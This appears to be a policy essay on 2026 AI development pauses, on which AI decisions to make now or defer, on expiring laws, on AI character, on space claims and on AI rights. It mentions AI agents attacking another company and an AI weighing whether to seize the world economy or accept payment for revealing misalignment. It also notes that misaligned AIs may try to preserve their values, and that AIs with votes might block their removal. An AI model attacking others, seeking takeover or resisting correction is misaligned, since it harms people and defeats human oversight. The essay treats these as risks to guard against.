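The most obvious way a slowdown can fail is that only the careful companies stop. If two cautious companies pause and a reckless one doesn't, the reckless one may build the first superintelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI paused separately in 2026, each for its own reasons, so they risked this failure. It doesn't seem to have happened, since they still had the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's index that autumn. They could pause for a few weeks without falling behind because they were already ahead, but a longer pause would put that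 lead at much greater risk.

A pause can also lead to a bigger jump between one model and the next, because companies that stop training large models can still buy chips and improve their methods, then use them all at once when the pause ends. If the computing power available for a training run doubles each year, a run delayed by six weeks could be about 8% larger, while one delayed by two years could be four times as large. People would then have less experience with anything in between. Checkpoints reduce this risk somewhat, since companies would pass them at different times instead of all restarting on one date.

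Slowing AI development may make it harder for outsiders to see. Some developers might work in secret, and Amodei acknowledges that any international deal would need credible verification because a hidden project could shift the balance of power. Companies can also openly withhold their best models from the public while using them in-house. Outsiders then see technology that is several months old and may think they have more time than they do. Anthropic's pause on general release could have this effect, though its evaluators are supposed to prevent that if they get the access Anthropic promised them.

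A pause at the wrong time may achieve little and make people unwilling to try again. Bostrom's models favour a pause once AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. The 2026 pauses came earlier, but they were responses to real problems. OpenAI's agents had already attacked another company, and developers can fix weak controls before AGI exists. But if there is no serious accident in the next few months, people may conclude that the delays were pointless, even if the delays prevented one.

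Slowing AI development may also allow harm that faster progress would have prevented. About 170,000 people die each day, so if a technology could prevent all of these deaths, delaying it by six weeks would mean about seven million more deaths. Delaying one training run by six weeks would lead to far fewer, because many other steps separate the run from a new medicine, and AI couldn't prevent every death. But someone who argues for a ten-year delay has to take the figure seriously. Other dangers, such as engineered viruses, also continue during the delay.

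The last danger, which MIRI's proposed off switch shares, is that an authority able to block training could exempt its friends or keep a temporary rule in place indefinitely. This did not happen in 2026 because no such authority existed. Amodei asks for clear procedures before the authorities block a model. These would help, but the companies and officials who stood to gain from an exemption would also try to influence the procedures.

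## Which decisions should be made now, and which left open?

The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, which isn't enough time to deliberate about everything advanced AI will affect. So people have to choose which decisions to make soon and which to leave for later.

The legislature that considered letting AIs own property gained from waiting only under certain conditions. Turning those conditions into questions gives a test for other decisions:

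1. Is there a deadline, after which somebody else or the course of events will have settled the matter?
2. Can people reverse the decision if it turns out badly?
3. Will waiting teach them anything that could change their choice?
4. Will the people who decide later be better placed, with more knowledge, decent motives and the power to act?

People can make most reversible decisions right away. If a decision is irreversible but has no deadline, they should usually wait, as long as they expect to learn something and trust whoever will decide later. The hard decisions are irreversible ones with a deadline. Splitting these sometimes helps. For example, a government that has to rule on asteroid mining this year can license one mine for ten years without deciding who owns the asteroids.

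The last chance to prevent a danger may come long before the danger itself. Voters who want to limit a president's control over military AI, for example, may have to act before the president has that control, even if nobody would misuse it for years.

### Can the rest be left to later AI?

Decisions about AI could be better if made later, because superintelligence might help to make them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a sceptic who would therefore leave almost everything until superintelligence exists, and work only on alignment now. The sceptic argues that a misaligned superintelligence will take over, so that nobody's plans for space law will matter, while an aligned one can make better plans than people can today.

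MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can wait. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery, searching for new drugs by hand today brings only a brief benefit. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late.

But some problems will arise before any AI can solve them. A small group could seize a country using AI well short of superintelligence, and nobody else could then use a more capable system to restore the balance of power, because that group would control it.

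Other opportunities close early. Political terms last for years, so whoever holds office when an intelligence explosion begins may stay in office throughout. Limits on power within a country are easier to agree on before anyone knows who will win, as is a deal between the United States and China to share the benefits of superintelligence. Machine learning researchers can put pressure on a reckless company by refusing to work for it, but only while it still needs them.

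Good advice also has to reach the people in charge. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* pointed out in 2025 that American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs couldn't easily use the best publicly available models. Changing the rules, training staff, and building enough trust that officials will listen to advice they dislike all take time.

The sceptic's better argument is that much of today's work will soon be very cheap. If the cost of a given level of AI performance keeps falling tenfold a year, research that takes a year's budget now would take about five weeks' budget next year, provided AI can do it. MacAskill partly agrees, suggesting that donors could pay for large amounts of strategy research by AI shortly before AGI arrives.

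That is a good reason not to spend years perfecting a draft law. It is a weaker reason to postpone work that takes judgement, where METR found AI to be lagging, and it hardly applies to elections or to building trust between governments. Leaving a problem to later AI can also require an early decision. If people want superintelligence to help them plan the settlement of other stars, they have to stop anyone from launching settlers before it can help.

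### Commitments that expire

People can also make temporary decisions. In the last essay of *Better Futures*, MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions end after a set period unless people vote to renew them. He thinks this suits questions that nobody is yet wise enough to settle, including AI rights and the use of space.

Thomas Jefferson argued to James Madison that every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years", because the earth belongs to the living. Medicine that stopped ageing would weaken his argument, since the people who made a law would still be living under it.

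MacAskill's example of success is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. It began in 1964 under interim agreements. Negotiations over permanent agreements started in 1969, and those agreements came into force in 1973. Making the first agreements temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

Choosing an expiry date is harder when technology is accelerating. If progress were ten times faster than usual, a 20-year law would span two centuries' worth of change. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. Suppose it expires once AI companies have used a total of ten times the computation they used in its first year. It would last ten years if their yearly use stayed the same, but only about three if their use grew 2.5-fold a year. Somebody would have to measure the computation, and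 companies might hide some of it.

A rule can also have a trigger instead of a starting date. For example, limits on claiming resources in space could begin once the space economy reaches 1% the size of Earth's. Countries may accept such a rule more easily while none of them is near the limit. But they need to define the trigger carefully, because by the Space Foundation's broad count, which includes satellite television and navigation, the space economy was worth $613 billion in 2024, already more than half of that threshold.

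MacAskill admits that rival groups might spend enormous sums competing for influence each time a temporary commitment comes up for renewal.

### Do temporary laws really end?

Legislatures have put expiry dates on laws for centuries. Between 1689 and 1777, British acts suspending habeas corpus, which let the government hold people without trial, lasted five months on average, according to Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament*.

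Few researchers have counted how often temporary laws lapse. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, reports that most of those he studied in Israel's parliament, the Knesset, expired. Temporary laws rose from 3.5% of laws in the first Knesset to 15.4% in the nineteenth. His findings cast doubt on scholars' hope that such laws encourage governments to experiment and learn. A former Knesset member complains in Shomrim's *The political turmoil* that temporary laws hinder long-term reform.

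Emergency powers seem harder to end. Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022) warns that emergency measures often continue past their expiry dates. In the United States, 16 provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act, mostly on surveillance, were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the other two until they lapsed in 2020.

Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, asked Israelis whether the security service should be allowed to use physical force when interrogating Jewish citizens in terrorism cases. In the first of three experiments, 1,206 people read about a policy that was either new or already in force. People were more willing to extend an existing policy than to approve a new one, although nothing they read suggested that it had worked. They were also more willing to approve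 a temporary policy when the researchers presented it as a compromise. Together, these effects could lead people step by step to a permanent rule they would have rejected at the start.

The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so legislators might behave differently. But Motsenok and colleagues also review case studies in which legislators often extended counterterrorism laws without further debate.

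A temporary start makes agreement easier, which was an advantage for Intelsat but a danger to people under interrogation. *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* (Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit, 2019) argues that legislators shouldn't use temporary laws merely to overcome opposition. It probably matters who can refuse the renewal, since a country could decline Intelsat's permanent terms but a suspect can't refuse the renewal of an interrogation law.

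Expiry dates work best when the threat of expiry is credible and lawmakers must actively choose to renew, according to a study of American states summarised in Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*. The study tested whether these laws made government leaner and more efficient, as Cicero Institute's *New Research* explains, so it is only indirect evidence about civil liberties. For emergency laws, Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Sunset clauses and post-legislative scrutiny* identifies reviews as central to whether expiry dates work. A review should finish before the vote on renewal and be run by people who don't use the powers.

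Expiry dates are a bad idea for laws that restrain the powerful. After Watergate, Congress passed a law providing for independent prosecutors to investigate senior officials, but gave it an expiry date. The law lapsed in 1992, returned in 1994 and lapsed for good in 1999, after investigations had hurt both parties. The officials it restrained could escape it just by letting it lapse. It therefore seems better for new powers to expire by default and for limits on power to stay in force unless repealed.

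### Applying the test

The table applies the four questions to four decisions about AI.

| Decision | Is there a deadline? | Can people reverse it? | Will waiting teach much? | Will later deciders be better placed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against seizing power with AI | Yes, before AI makes a takeover feasible | Yes, though a takeover may be permanent | Only details | No, if a takeover comes first |
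| The character of AI models | Yes, at every release | Mostly, for now | Yes, from use | Perhaps, if more people have a say |
| Large claims in space | Yes, before anyone can make them | Probably not | Yes | Yes, unless a few have already won |
| The legal standing of AIs | Perhaps, before ownership becomes a habit | Basic protections yes, votes perhaps not | Unknown | They may know more, but also profit more from AIs |

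### Safeguards against seizing power

This is the clearest case for acting early, because a takeover would also settle who makes the later decisions.

Governments can already outline which orders a military AI should refuse and who may change its instructions. Companies can train models not to help with a coup, and let outsiders check that nobody has given a model a secret loyalty. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries. All these measures should have regular reviews but no expiry date. A permanent world authority over AI should wait, because it would concentrate the kind of power these measures are meant to limit.

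MacAskill says in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (80000_Hours, 2026) that many people who worry about existential risk favour concentrating power so that a strong authority could prevent the misuse of AI. He calls this "not an insane view" but rejects it, partly because he distrusts any single ruler's values. Both sides could still agree to ban secret loyalties, but they would disagree about how many people should have access to the most capable models.

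### The character of AI models

It makes sense for companies to decide on an AI's character early and review the decision often. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* uses "character" for traits such as how obedient, honest or altruistic an AI is, and in what circumstances. Companies can't leave these traits undecided, because every model they release behaves in some way. But they can change the next model, and they learn a lot from how people use the current one.

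MacAskill describes a range of possible characters for AI, from one that obeys every instruction, harmful or not, to one that has its own goals and helps people only when it wants to. He favours an AI in between, which refuses seriously harmful requests and encourages people to consider others, but doesn't promote a particular moral view.

His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objects that many people find it creepy for an AI to weigh their request against a plan to improve them. They might accept this from an AI that shares their values, but not from one whose makers have a very different philosophy. The objection is serious because a handful of people in a few companies choose those values. MacAskill would stick to broad, uncontroversial aims, but people elsewhere may object to aims that are uncontroversial in California.

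For now, companies could require their AIs to be honest, resist flattery and refuse to help anyone seize power. They can also draft answers to harder cases, such as what an AI should do when honesty would cause harm. Forethought published *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* in October 2026.

Companies should wait before letting an AI act on its own moral judgement against the wishes of the people responsible for it. MacAskill gives a reason to move towards this eventually. An AI that reasons fairly well about morality might correct its own mistakes, while one with slightly wrong values would probably try to preserve them. But he admits that this can conflict with keeping AI correctable by people. Until people can check an AI's moral reasoning, it is safer for them to keep the ability to correct the AI.

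*The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) argues that competition leaves companies some freedom to choose an AI's character, that some valuable changes require little sacrifice, and that early choices affect later ones. If early choices do have this effect, early mistakes could last too, which is another reason for regular reviews.

### Claims in space

Small claims in space are very different from large ones. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *One Small Step* (2023), lifting a cubic metre of water into low Earth orbit costs over $1 million, so ice on the Moon could be valuable for making rocket fuel. The memo also promotes lunar helium-3 as a source of clean energy, which is premature because nobody has a working fusion power plant. Still, banning all mining would mean giving up potential benefits. Since 2015, American law has let citizens and companies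 own what they extract in space. Governments could grant temporary licences and learn from the first mines.

Limits on very large claims to resources in space should be set before anyone can make such claims. One of MacAskill's examples is a rule that no country or company may harness most of the Sun's output, or claim most of the star systems within reach, this century. Another, which he credits to Toby Ord, would allow travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement. Hardly anyone would lose from either rule today, which makes them easier to adopt but also helps explain why governments haven't discussed them seriously.

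Decisions about how to divide the stars, and about the final rules for settling them, can wait. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* shows how much those rules might involve. Every probe that left the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI, which would stop the new colony from seizing other people's resources, creating vast suffering or endangering the rest of the universe. The AI would have to be on board from the start, because one sent later might never catch up. The article acknowledges that this would itself be a form of lock-in, and that a flaw shared by every copy could be disastrous. People can work on such a design now, but they have good reason to delay the first launch until they trust it.

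Delaying interstellar launches with a ban that expires on a set date would avoid the endless veto that Hanson feared in a long reflection, but a race to launch could start the day the ban expired.

Society and Space's *The Final Frontier?* objects to all private claims in space because they close off something that should benefit everyone, but Goldstein and Salib prefer private claims over common ownership. Temporary licences leave the choice between the two open, but miners who have invested money will lobby hard to renew them.

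### AIs that might be conscious

MacAskill expects some decisions about AI rights to be made soon, for commercial reasons. Companies are already legal persons, and businesses may want AI agents to have a similar status. Other decisions could be made by default, as people get used to owning AIs and profiting from them.

People may not learn much by waiting. Researchers could still disagree in ten years about which systems are conscious. MacAskill also expects companies to train their AIs not to demand rights, which would make an AI's statements almost useless as evidence.

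Some protections would do little harm even if AIs feel nothing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests requiring that any sentient AI be able to express its interests accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons and ask to leave its situation. It also suggests a ban on simulating living people without their consent. Governments could adopt rules like these provisionally and apply them to AIs that might be sentient. They should wait to give AIs the vote, because AIs can copy themselves and might use their votes to block any attempt to take that right away.

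Contracts with AIs are harder to classify. MacAskill wants people to be able to make them, for example to pay an AI that reveals it is misaligned. A risk-averse AI might prefer a guaranteed payment to a gamble on taking over. In his example, an AI has a 50% chance of seizing a world economy worth about a quadrillion dollars. If it were indifferent to risk, it would give up the attempt only for $500 trillion or more, but a risk-averse AI might accept far less.

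A deal like this works only if the AI believes people will pay. It has little reason to trust a law that could expire before the payment is due. The law could allow no new contracts after its expiry date, but it would have to keep protecting existing ones.

Salib and Goldstein argue that economic rights for AIs could make humans safer, whether or not the AIs are conscious. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this is possible but warn that more freedom could make it easier for AIs to take over. People who think no computer can be conscious may see no reason for welfare protections.

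### When ignorance meets a deadline

Suppose a company is about to run a billion copies of a new AI. Protecting them would give up 1 point of benefit, but would prevent 20 points of harm if they can suffer. Protection is worthwhile if the chance that they can suffer is above 5%. One expert puts that chance at 1% and another at 30%, and no experiment can show which is closer. The test gives no clear answer here, because the upcoming launch is a reason to decide now, while not knowing whether the copies can suffer is a reason to wait.

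The company could postpone the deadline by running a thousand copies instead of a billion. This would reduce the possible harm while people look for better evidence, though a rival might run a billion copies anyway.

If the deadline is fixed, people can choose the option that would be easier to reverse if it proved wrong. For example, if they wrongly let AIs refuse some tasks, they would lose some useful work until they changed the rule, but they might never regain control after wrongly letting AIs vote.

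When someone says a decision about AI can't wait, people should check that the deadline is real, because claiming one is an easy way to cut a debate short. A company that says a rival will act within months should have to show its evidence to someone who doesn't stand to gain from the decision.

Sometimes waiting too long and acting too soon can both cause permanent harm. Nobody can undo the suffering of a billion minds, and people might never recover from losing control to AIs they freed too soon. Decision-makers would have to compare these harms using their current moral views, including any errors that a longer debate might have corrected.
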